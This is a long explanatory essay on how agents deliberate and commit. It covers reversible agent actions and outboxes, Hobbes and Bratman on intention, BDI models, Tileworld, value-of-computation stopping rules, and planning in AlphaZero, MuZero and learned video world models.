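An agent can't take back a message once someone has read it, so some systems delay sending messages. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) borrows transactions from databases, where a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all. The system makes an agent's file changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks all the changes and messages together and either releases or cancels them.

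Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a fault by reading logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and writes a message to the team. Each step looks harmless, but the message may give away the key. They tested 45 tasks with similar risks. Without protection, the agents broke the rules in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Undoing local changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because they ran the tests themselves on the kind of fault they had built Cordon to catch.

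An outbox makes an action cancellable, but it doesn't show what the action would lead to. An agent deciding which of two suppliers to ask for a discount can put a message to each in the outbox, but neither supplier will reply while the messages are unsent. To compare their replies, the agent must either send the messages or use a world model to predict what the suppliers would say.

If a trial has already affected something outside it, the remaining option is compensation, a further action that makes up for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that automate this. SagaLLM works out compensating actions when it plans a task and carries them out in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS records its actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

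Compensating for a trial's effects may repair the damage, but it doesn't make the trial reversible. Someone who received a notification, for example, still knows about it after the system cancels it. Even restoring a file can do harm, because it erases any changes a colleague has made in the meantime. *Task-State Governance* warns against giving users an "illusion of complete reversibility" and marks effects that the system can't compensate for.

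Few systems offer a way to undo what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found one in only 27 of 435 works. Most of those 27 deal with the agent's own memory or an unfinished task, and even fewer systems can undo an effect such as a payment.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes labelling each action, before an agent takes it, with one of five classes based on how the system could recover from it. The label may depend on the installation, since a deletion is recoverable only if someone keeps a backup. By default, the accompanying program prompts for approval before actions in the three classes where recovery is hardest.

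## Commitment and its suspension

When an AI system commits to an option, it stops comparing that option with the alternatives. Once the box robot has settled on walking round the box, it doesn't compare that route with pushing east again unless something gives it a reason to. Preferring an option, predicting that it will take it, and starting to move can all look like commitment, but the system can do any of these while it is still comparing options.

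A person can lean towards an option, or predict that they will choose it, without committing to it. Someone with two job offers may lean towards the job in Oslo for weeks without accepting it. Hájek's diner may be certain, before she orders, that she will order red wine. Her waiter might predict the order just as well, but he can't commit her to it.

Movement can also start before commitment or long after it. The van can leave the depot before the choice between the bridge and the long road is made, if both routes begin on the same street. The rats in Kay and colleagues' maze were already running up the stem while their cells alternated between representing the two arms. But someone who books an August flight in March has committed five months before she flies.

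### Hobbes and the last appetite

Chapter 6 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651; Renascence Editions) describes deliberation as a series of desires. A person wants to do something when she foresees good consequences and wants to avoid it when she foresees bad ones, and she goes back and forth until she has done it or thinks it impossible. Hobbes defines the will as the last desire before she acts or refrains. He concludes that animals also deliberate and have wills, because they waver in the same way.

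Hobbes connects the word "deliberation" with liberty, since deliberation is "a putting an end to the liberty we had" of doing the thing or leaving it. Information Philosopher's *De-liberation* gives the usual derivation, from the Latin for weighing on scales. Hobbes's etymology is probably wrong, but he is right that both courses are open until deliberation ends, when one of them closes.

Hobbes calls only the last want before an act the will. If earlier wants could make an act voluntary, he argues, earlier aversions could make it involuntary, and the same act would be both. So a woman who decides on Monday to resign on Friday has only an inclination until she hands in the letter. This leaves no room for committing in advance, which most planning depends on. A robot that had planned a forty-step route would still be deliberating about the last step until it took that step.

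It also matters why a want comes last. Suppose the woman is wavering over whether to join a colleague in a lift, and the doors begin to close at a moment when she happens to want to. She steps in, though two seconds earlier she would have stayed out. This fits Hobbes's definition of the will, which requires only that a want come last, but the timing of the doors determined what she did. Hobbes has the material for a better account. He thinks that these wants arise from foresight of consequences, that whoever foresees them best deliberates best, and that deliberation takes the form "If this be done, then this will follow", which is a counterfactual.

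### Plans that resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that an intention can settle a question long before the time to act, and that it then shapes what a person thinks about. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this idea into a design for machines. They started from the fact that thinking takes time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change and undermine its assumptions.

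In their example, an agent plans to attend a meeting. She now has to work out how to get there, but she needn't consider anything that would stop her, and she can plan the rest of her day assuming she will attend. A plan can also leave details open. She may decide to pick up a book on the way without yet deciding which credit card to use.

In the proposed design, one component generates ways of carrying out existing plans, and another generates options when the environment changes. A filter then checks whether each option is compatible with the agent's plans. Only compatible options go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other and adds the one it chooses to its plans as a new intention. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, so it may have to be imprecise. It may let through some options that conflict with the plans and block others that don't.

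An agent that never looked at blocked options would miss emergencies and windfalls. The design therefore includes an override, a list of conditions under which the agent considers a blocked option. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone with train tickets and a hotel booked for a Broadway musical, who hears that a favourite artist is about to play near home. The override lets her consider the concert. An agent can reconsider a plan without revising it, so she may still go to New York.

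The override can go wrong in two ways, which Bratman and colleagues set out by asking what deliberation would have concluded.

| Does the override reopen the plan? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent switches to the new option |
| Yes | No | The agent spends time confirming its plan |
| No | No | The agent saves that time |
| No | Yes | The agent misses the new option |

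Bratman and colleagues point out that even the cases in the first and last rows are less clear than they look, because deliberation takes time there too. An agent that misses a slightly better option may still achieve more by getting on with its work.

Cariani explains why we can't expect the ideal override, which would reopen a plan exactly when deliberation would change it. An override that always identified those cases would make deliberation unnecessary, and one that took as much effort as deliberation would save nothing. He suggests that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a single respect, one the agent can check with almost no effort. The traveller can tell at once that she loves this artist, without working out what it would cost to cancel the hotel. He accepts that an agent that can deliberate with little effort doesn't need a separate filter.

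*Beyond Deliberation* (2026) summarises valuationism, the view of some philosophers that people consult stored values at every decision and that intentions explain little. The paper argues that a system driven purely by value can't filter options as intentions do, because intentions also exclude options that the agent would value highly. But it accepts that commitments can weaken without deliberation. Someone who has planned a career may find months later that the plan no longer moves her, although she never reconsidered it. The paper proposes that memory gradually changes how attractive the plan seems, and that she starts deliberating again only once the change is large enough to make it worth the effort.

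### Judging an option best and choosing it

After weighing her options, a person may still have to choose. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will V* (2009) distinguish deciding *that* an action is best, which produces a belief, from deciding *to* do it, which produces an intention. This raises the question of why people need the second step. If the intention always follows the belief, the step adds nothing, and if it can differ from the belief, the step only gives people a chance to go wrong.

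Holton answers that people often can't complete the first step, because several options look good and they can't work out in the time available which is best. They still have to do something, and by choosing, they form an intention without finishing the comparison.

In *The Act of Choice*, Holton distinguishes choosing from picking, as when a person picks a can of soup. Someone who picks knows that her method is effectively random, whereas someone who chooses doesn't know whether the process behind her choice is random, and very often it isn't. Experienced fire-fighters and nurses who care for newborns can choose well without being able to explain how. Holton therefore concludes that judgements about what is best often come after the choice.

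This is awkward for the fourth condition, which requires commitment to wait for results. The lecture notes discuss experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people faced with a row of identical objects tended to judge the right-most one the best. Holton thinks it more plausible that they first chose the right-most object and then inferred that it must be the best. If so, their comparison came too late to affect the choice. (Some language models may likewise fix their answer before the reasoning trace begins.)

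Holton also describes a more common pattern, in which an option appeals to someone, she imagines acting on it, and what she imagines strengthens or weakens the appeal. The fourth condition allows this. As long as what she imagines could still turn her against the option, she is only leaning toward it and has not committed.

### Commitment as pruning

Rao and Georgeff (2013) gave Bratman's ideas a mathematical form in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*. (The paper dates from 1991 and went online in 2013.) Their model is one of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs, which represent an agent's intentions separately from its beliefs and desires.

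The model represents each possible world as a tree with a single past and a branching future. The agent considers several worlds because it doesn't know which one it is in. The branches within each world are the actions open to it. Its belief worlds contain every branch it thinks it could take, and its goal worlds keep only the branches it considers worth pursuing. The agent commits by pruning these further, so that its intention worlds keep only the branches it has chosen. Under a condition that Rao and Georgeff call strong realism, an agent can't intend something it doesn't believe to be an option.

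Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He is sure to keep his seat if he runs again, but he could run for the Senate instead, or retire. He can also commission a poll asking whether voters approve of his switching to the Senate. He considers four worlds, since the poll can come out yes or no and he can win or lose a Senate race. Retirement is in his belief worlds but not in his goal worlds, because he doesn't take it seriously. A Senate seat is worth 300 to him, a House seat 200 and a lost Senate race 100.

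His intention depends on how he deliberates. If he compares the worst outcome of each option, the House is worth 200 and the Senate 100, so he intends to stand for the House whatever the poll shows. If he compares averages and has a chance *p* of winning the Senate race, running is worth

300*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 + 200*p*

This is more than 200 only if *p* is above one half. In the example, a yes has a probability of 0.42 and raises his chance above one half, while a no leaves it below. Phil therefore intends to take the poll, then run for the Senate after a yes or the House after a no. He has committed to the poll and to a way of using its result, but not yet to either race.

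The model also includes the filtering that Bratman described. If Phil already intended to stand for the Senate, his decision tree would contain no House branch. The model doesn't cover when Phil should reopen an intention, which Rao and Georgeff left for later work.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear. Each hole is worth points, which the agent earns by reaching the hole before it vanishes. They measured an agent's effectiveness as the share of the available points it earned.

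The experiments varied how fast the world changed, how long the agent took to make a plan, and how many steps of a plan it carried out before planning again. A bold agent finished its whole plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent planned again after every step.

When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent much of their time remaking plans that were still good. When it changed fast, the cautious agents did better, because the bold ones often walked to holes that had already vanished. Kinny and Georgeff also found that bold agents did better if they replanned after certain events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

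Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one second, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 seconds. A cautious agent plans before each step and needs 30 seconds, so it misses any hole that lasts only 20. But if the hole vanishes after four seconds, the bold agent keeps walking for another eight, while the cautious agent discovers that the hole has gone when it next starts to plan, at six seconds.

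The best degree of commitment therefore depends on the environment and on how long planning takes. If planning took no time, an agent would lose nothing by reconsidering after every step. The results come from a single agent in a very simple world, so they show the direction of the effect but not how strongly a warehouse robot should commit to its plans.

### Choosing without taking a decision

Bergstra, a computer scientist, would not say that any of these agents takes decisions. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (Bergstra, 2012) defines a decision as an act by someone in a specified role who has explicit intentions and expects the decision to further them. The act produces a tangible piece of information, such as a signed contract, which may prompt others to carry it out.

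"Action determination" is his term for the more ordinary process of working out what to do next. A driver does this when a traffic light has just turned red and she has to decide whether to stop and how hard to brake. A customer does it when nobody is serving him and he wonders how much longer to wait.

Bergstra holds that software agents "choose without deciding", and he gives two reasons. Intelligent behaviour doesn't require a program to store its intentions, expectations and decisions explicitly, though a designer could make it do so. He also finds it hard to imagine an artificial agent having authority over others unless it impersonates a human who has it. He denies that animals take decisions and doubts that large groups of people do. He admits that his definition is exotic, and he calls taking decisions an advanced but not impossible feature for artificial agents.

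Bergstra's second reason depends on what people allow a program to do. If a company lets a purchasing program issue orders and the warehouse staff act on them, the program already has some of the authority he found hard to imagine.

Taking a decision in his sense and committing after deliberation can also occur separately. A chess program that compares its moves and settles on one meets the fourth condition, although it may have no role and produce no document. An official who signs a permit may have taken a decision even if her staff worked out its whole content and she compared nothing, because Bergstra treats working out the content as preparation. (Whether a commitment must also be the system's own act, in a sense that makes it responsible, is a separate matter.)

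### Waiting for a result

A system can wait without deliberating. When a bank holds a large transfer for a day so that the customer can report fraud, its software has already chosen to pay and compares no options while it waits. Commitment is suspended only if the system is waiting for the result of a comparison that could still change its choice.

Phil's wait for the poll could be of either kind. If he compares averages, the poll will settle which race he enters. If he looks only at the worst outcomes, he will stand for the House whatever the result, and waiting only delays his announcement. Someone watching him wait could not tell which was the case.

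Random waiting also fails the test, even when it is useful. On some computer networks, two devices that transmit at the same moment garble each other's messages, so each waits a random time before trying again. The wait makes another collision less likely, but neither device uses it to compare anything. Similarly, the woman at the lift had thought about consequences, but the doors ended her wavering at an arbitrary moment.

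An indecisive person has learned all they can from comparing the options and still doesn't commit. More time helps only someone who has something left to work out. Buridan's ass has nothing left to find out about the two bales of hay, so it should just pick one.

An engineer can check whether a machine suspends commitment by interfering with how it compares its options. She can speed up the comparison and see whether the action comes sooner, or swap the results for the two options before they reach the part of the program that chooses and see whether the choice changes. The second check is more important because it tests whether the comparison affects the choice. A chess program that plays the same move whatever its search returns fails this check, however long it searches. The first check is less reliable, since a program that always takes ten seconds to move would fail it even if it spends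 all that time searching.

Most comparisons probably confirm the option that looked best at the start. A robot that checks the route it ranked first and keeps it has deliberated as much as one that switches, as long as a different result would have made it switch.

### When to stop comparing

Further comparison can improve a choice, but it has a cost. As Rao and Georgeff report, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating computations as actions, with values of their own. A system should then run another simulation only if it expects the simulation to improve its choice by more than the simulation costs:

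net value of a simulation = expected value of the best option afterwards − expected value of the best option now − cost

Take a delivery planner with two routes. Route A is worth 0.60. Route B is tighter, and the planner doesn't yet know whether its timings work out. If they do, which has a probability of 0.2, B is worth 0.85. Otherwise it is worth 0.475. Its average value is

0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.475 = 0.55

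If the planner has to commit now, it should take A. One more detailed simulation would show whether B's timings work.

| Result of the simulation | Probability | Best route | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's timings work | 0.2 | B | 0.85 |
| B's timings don't work | 0.8 | A | 0.60 |

The average value after the simulation is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.65, which is 0.05 more than taking A now. All of that gain comes from the one case in five where the planner switches to B and gains 0.25, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If running the simulation lowers the value by 0.02, perhaps because the van leaves a little later, the planner can expect 0.63 and should run it. If it lowers the value by 0.06, the planner can expect only 0.59, so it should commit to A without running the simulation.

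Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to keep deliberating. The simulation would be worth nothing if A were worth 0.90, because B could never beat it, or if A were worth 0.40, because B would win even with bad timings. The planner would be just as uncertain about B in both cases. The gain is greatest, at 0.06, when A is worth 0.55 and the two routes look equally good on average. Unlike Buridan's ass, the planner can still learn something that would break the tie.

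The gain also depends on how accurate the simulation is. If the simulation is wrong 10% of the time, the gain falls from 0.05 to 0.035, and if it is wrong 30% of the time, the gain falls to 0.005. A planner that overestimates its world model's accuracy will run simulations that aren't worth running and rely too much on their results.

A system that considers one simulation at a time can stop too early. Suppose that the planner needs two runs to learn anything about B, and that each run lowers the total value by 0.02. The first run alone looks like a loss of 0.02, so a planner that considers only the next run will commit to A, even though the two runs together would lower the total value by 0.04 and raise it by 0.05.

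A planner could consider whole sequences of simulations instead, but working out their value also takes time. If the planner first had to check whether that calculation was worthwhile, and then whether the check was worthwhile, and so on, it would never start. At some point it has to use a quick rule of thumb without checking it, such as a fixed time limit or stopping when the leading option hasn't changed for a while.

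## Search programs tested against the conditions

A chess engine compares its options in code that engineers can read. They can see which options it simulated, what each simulation returned and how the results led to its move, so the engine is much easier to test against the four conditions than a rat. It is harder to tell whether the simulations are accurate and how often they change what the engine does.

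### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one simulation at a time, using the results so far to decide where the next simulation should go. It repeats the first four of these steps many times before taking the last.

1. Select. Starting from the present state, the program takes the option with the highest score, then the highest-scoring option in the state that follows, and so on until it reaches an option it hasn't yet tried there.
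2. Expand. It runs the world model on that option and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Evaluate. It estimates how good the new state is, either by simulating random actions from there or by running a trained network.
4. Back up. It returns along the path to the start. For every option on the path, it adds one to the number of visits and includes the new estimate in the option's average.
5. Commit. Once it has used up its simulations, it performs the option that it visited most often from the present state.

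The score in the first step is

score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have taken the option so far, and *P* is the probability that the policy gives it. *N* is the number of simulations that have taken any option from this state, and *n* is the number that have taken this one. The constant *c* sets the weight of the second term relative to *Q*. That term is larger for options with a higher *P*. It shrinks when the program tries the option and grows slowly while the program tries others, so the search concentrates on options that have done well without abandoning the rest.

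The box robot's policy gave pushing east a probability of 0.7 and walking round 0.3, although their payoffs are −0.10 and 0.70 respectively. In this example, *c* is 1, *Q* is 0 for an untried option, and each simulation runs to the end of its branch and returns the final payoff. *N* starts at 0, so both scores are 0, and the program follows its policy.

| Simulations so far | Score for pushing east | Score for walking round | Next simulation |
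|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Push east |
| 1 | −0.10 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30 | Walk round |
| 2 | −0.10 + 0.7 × 1.41/2 = 0.39 | 0.70 + 0.3 × 1.41/2 = 0.91 | Walk round |

After three simulations, the program has tried walking round twice and pushing east once. If it stops there, it commits to walking round, even though its policy rates pushing east higher. If it continues, it keeps simulating walking round until the eighth simulation, when the score for pushing east has risen to 0.83, against 0.81 for walking round. Simulating the push again is wasteful here because the result is always the same. In chess, by contrast, a second visit to a move can follow a different reply and return a different result.

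The program chooses by visit count rather than by average because one bad estimate can give an option a very high average after a single visit. The program then visits that option more, and its average falls.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) combined this kind of search with a neural network in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program was AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. Its only built-in knowledge of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go was the rules, which gave it a perfect world model. The network took a position and output a probability for each move (*P* in the formula) and an estimate of the game's result.

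AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training moved the network's estimates towards the results of the games, and its probability for each move towards that move's share of the visits in the search. In the box example, those shares are one third for pushing east and two thirds for walking round, so training would lower the policy's 0.7. The policy gradually gets better at predicting the search's results, so later searches start from better suggestions.

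In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. In a match of 100 games at one minute per move, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero succeeded with so few positions because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

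Two years later, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that searches without being given the rules. One network turns what MuZero observes into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third estimates the policy and value of any hidden state. MuZero trains all three together on five-step sequences, and only to predict rewards, values and the policy that the search recommends, so a hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board.

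The program is still given the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the imagined positions it searches. It can search past the end of a game, where training should have taught it to keep predicting the same result. It matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best learning program, which didn't search, in 42 of them.

MuZero ran 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in the board games, which took about a tenth of a second in Go. A fixed budget like this is a crude stopping rule that requires no further calculation. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given up to ten seconds per move, and did as well as a search with the real rules. In Atari, the improvement was slight and ended at around 100 simulations.

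Murphy describes several later versions of MuZero. Stochastic MuZero handles games of chance, Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions, and EfficientZero also trains the model to predict its own next hidden state.

### Planning with learned video models

A robot arm has no rulebook and too many possible movements to list. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner for such an arm. The researchers first trained a network on a large set of videos and images to turn camera images into features. They then trained a world model on less than 62 hours of robot arm video. Given the current features, the arm's position and a movement, this model predicts the features of the next frame without generating the frame itself.

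A person gives the planner a picture of the goal. The planner samples 800 movements at random, predicts where each leads, and measures how far the predicted features are from those of the goal picture. It keeps the best candidates, samples new ones around them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm then makes one movement of at most about 13 centimetres, and the planner starts again from a new camera image. This procedure, called the cross-entropy method, compares simulated options as tree search does, but without building a tree.

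The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

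Planning took 16 seconds per movement. It took four minutes with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, even though the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates. Each simulated movement took about 0.002 seconds with the first model and 0.3 seconds with Cosmos. The pick-and-place task ran for 18 movements, so the arm needed nearly five minutes of planning with the first model and over an hour with Cosmos. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, credits this line of work with showing that planning benefits from predicting features instead of pixels and from giving the model the action as an input.

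People did part of the planning. For pick-and-place, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and fixed how many movements the arm would make toward each. Without them, the planner would have to predict much further ahead, and *V-JEPA 2* reports that the predictions get worse with every step.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up the same design to 8 billion adjustable numbers and trained it on data from 12 kinds of robot. Their planner works towards a single picture of the final state, even for pick-and-place. Larger models succeeded more often on a real arm. In tasks that involved moving an object, models with fewer than 2 billion adjustable numbers often opened the gripper after a grasp and dropped the object, while the others kept it closed.

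Planning has also become much faster, at least in simple simulated tasks. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports planning times of roughly 10 to 17 milliseconds, with a success rate of at least 99% on two of its four tasks. These times aren't comparable with the 16 seconds on a real arm. *LeWAM* (2026) found that extra computation soon stopped helping in a task where the program pushes a T-shaped block into place. Success levelled off after five rounds of refinement, and comparing more than eight candidate plans brought no consistent gain.

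### What the programs simulate, and from where

AlphaZero clearly meets the first condition, since it applies the rules to a position to get the one that a move would produce. MuZero is a harder case because nothing requires its hidden states to correspond to positions. Its simulations can still be wrong about the world, since it may predict ten points for an action that scores none. So it does simulate its options, but it may represent little about them beyond what affects the score.

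This would matter if the goal changed. Suppose engineers train MuZero to push boxes onto a target, and the colour of the box never affects the reward. The hidden states then don't have to record colour. If the engineers later want only blue boxes on the target, MuZero can't simply give its simulated outcomes new values, because those outcomes may not include which box is blue. V-JEPA 2-AC learned its features from general video, without any reward, so a person can give it a new goal picture without retraining it.

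*WA-JEPA* (2026) describes a program that tests the idea of comparison. The program starts with one proposed sequence of actions, predicts where it leads, and adjusts it. Other planners in the same experiments compare 300 candidates in each round. Sourbut would presumably call the program's method a reaction, as he does gradient descent, because it considers only one candidate at a time. The program is a borderline case under the four conditions because it changes its plan based on predicted consequences but never compares two finished plans.

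All these programs meet the third condition because every simulation starts from a stored copy of the present state, so a disastrous trial doesn't affect the next one. The remaining risk is that the world changes while the program is planning. If somebody moves the cup during 16 seconds of planning, the plan starts from a state that no longer exists. V-JEPA 2-AC limits the damage by committing to only one movement before it looks again, like the cautious agents in Tileworld. The program in *WA-JEPA* is bolder and carries out 25 actions before replanning.

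### Plans far from the policy

AlphaZero's world model is exact, so its simulations are counterfactually sound, meaning that a simulated sequence of moves leads to the same position it would in a real game. AlphaZero can still misjudge how good the position is where a simulation stops. If a program uses a learned model instead, its predictions during the simulation can be wrong too.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence earned. When the agent itself chose the actions, the predictions were almost exact for short sequences, but the errors grew as the sequences got longer.

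The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four actions in the other two, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error in its predicted reward. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents later learned, at least in the first two tasks. A longer search won't find a good plan if the model gives that plan a poor rating.

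This resembles the van's trouble with the icy bridge, since both models are unreliable about things their records rarely contain. But the agents could see the full state, whereas in the van's case the ice was hidden. The agents had too little experience of the actions they seldom took. Enough varied experience would fix that, but more records from the van's human drivers wouldn't help the van.

To find out how much the errors matter, He and colleagues removed the policy's influence on the search by giving every action the same *P*. They also replaced the network's estimates of value with random simulated play. Search in the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the real rules. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning improved on the policy alone by a limited amount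 in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

In MuZero, *P* therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. This is useful engineering, but it poses a problem for the second condition. Deliberation is most valuable when the policy underrates an option, as the box robot's policy underrates walking round, but MuZero's simulations are least reliable for those options. The tasks were small, and He and colleagues caution against applying the result to other learned models. In Go, MuZero gained a good deal from longer searches, so its model there must be accurate enough for the moves worth considering.

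One remedy is to train the world model on examples in which different actions follow from the same starting state. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) tests this approach. In a simulated task with two rooms, the typical error in predicting how the outcome responds to the action fell to about 3%. For an earlier model, LeWM, the error was larger than the effect being predicted. Planning success improved less, from 86% to 100% in that task, from 92% to 94% in pushing the T-shaped block, and from 66% to 80% in moving a cube. A planner can often pick the better of two actions even when its model is quite wrong about how much better it is.

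### How much the search changes

The fourth condition requires the program's commitment to depend on the results of its simulations. Tree search meets this condition by design, because options with better results get more visits. But every visit counts toward the final choice, including those the policy caused before any results came in.

Suppose the box robot's policy gives pushing east a higher probability, 0.99, and the other settings stay the same. The first 37 simulations all push east, although each returns −0.10. The 38th walks round, and so does every simulation after it. With a budget of 50, 37 simulations push east and 13 walk round, so the program pushes east and jams the box, even though walking round returned 0.70. Walking round gets the most simulations only once the budget reaches 75. So a search can find the better option and still commit to the worse one, because the policy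 gave the worse one too high a probability at the start.

AlphaZero reduces this danger by adding random noise to *P* during training, so that it tries moves to which the policy gives little probability. Murphy also describes Gumbel MuZero, which draws its candidate actions without repeating any, so that a small budget covers different options. He and his colleagues say it plays Go well with as few as two or four simulations.

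In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much MuZero's search contributes. They trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some purposes, on eight tasks including Sokoban, two Atari games and Go on a small board. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full program.

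| What the agent used tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked only one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. An agent that had learned with search but then acted straight from its policy achieved about nine tenths of the full score. In a further test of fully trained agents that excluded Go, search at decision time added 7.4 percentage points. This search made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy.

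These results don't mean that MuZero fails the fourth condition. A policy trained to anticipate the search will usually agree with it, even though the search could have overruled the policy. They do mean that a high score is poor evidence of deliberation, even for a program that contains a search. With the search switched off, the agent in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment no longer deliberates in any way that its code reveals, yet it scores nearly as well. (Its network might still look ahead internally, a possibility that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigate in another kind of agent.)

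More search could also lower scores. With 625 simulations per action, many more than in training, the agents scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below their usual level. Replacing the learned model with the real game improved scores by only about two points. The worst results came from a search that ignored the policy and tried every action in turn. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each once and choose the one with the best estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy without any search, even when the simulations used the real game, so errors in the world model can't explain the result. The value network had been trained mostly on states the policy leads to, and its estimates for other states were inaccurate.

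The robot planners depend on their simulations far more directly. V-JEPA 2-AC has no trained policy and samples its first candidates at random, so without the world model its choices would be random. Zholus and colleagues compared world models while keeping the planner's settings fixed for each robot, except for how far ahead it looked in harder tasks. They found that models with smaller prediction errors led to more successful plans. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a better predictor raised success on simulated arm tasks from 35.2% to 58.3%, with the same features and goal scoring. The full system, which also represents objects separately, reached 86.1%.

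Planning doesn't outperform a good policy in every task. In *Two Actions from One State*, a policy that imitates demonstrations solved 78% of the cube tasks, while the planner solved between 66% and 82%, depending on its world model. With the T-shaped block, the policy solved 74% of tasks and the planner between 74% and 94%.

### Options and scores that the program takes as given

One could accept all this and still object that these programs don't deliberate, because they never question their options or their scoring. AlphaZero considers every legal move, but not whether to lose on purpose to encourage a child. V-JEPA 2-AC will try to put a cup at the very edge of a table if the goal picture shows it there. On this view, people deliberated when they chose the goal, and the program only calculates for them. Dewey could be cited in support, since he thought deliberation at its best remakes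 the aims it started with.

The objection is right about the programs, but it limits what they deliberate about and doesn't show that they fail to deliberate. Aristotle's doctor takes healing as given and deliberates about how to heal. A ship's navigator who works out the safest course to a port the owner chose has still deliberated about the course. AlphaZero's position is similar, because its goal of winning was also chosen for it.

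The options are also less fixed than the objection suggests. Nobody wrote down the movements that V-JEPA 2-AC compares, and a chess program may consider sequences of moves that nobody has played before. The scoring is more fixed. The networks that estimate value change during training, but while the program is choosing a move, no simulation result can make it revise what it measures.

A fixed score can mislead a planner badly. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, its goal is just behind the wall between them, and the only door is at the far end. If the planner scores a state by how much it resembles the goal, standing against the wall may score very well. Simulating more movements won't correct this, because the simulations are already accurate and the error is in the score. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by training a network to estimate how far away the goal is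 in time. Using that estimate as its score, the planner solved every trial of a two-room task. The researchers made this change, and a planner using the old score could not have identified the need for it by searching longer.

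## Networks that learned to plan

Some networks have no tree search or world model in their code, yet play games as if they looked ahead. To find out whether one does, researchers have to look for plans among thousands of unlabelled numbers inside the network. The most thoroughly studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced its design, called DRC, in 2019. The network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Bush and colleagues trained a version with three recurrent layers, which update their memory three times before every move. Each update is called a tick. The network learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play, and nobody gave it a model of what a push does.

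The network's behaviour suggests planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that feeding a network of this design the opening position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%. But a network that relied on a large collection of rules of thumb might also do better with more time.

Bush and colleagues therefore set three requirements for planning. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence how it acts. These requirements overlap with the four conditions, but they don't include that the predictions be accurate or that one trial not affect the next.

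### Reading plans off the board

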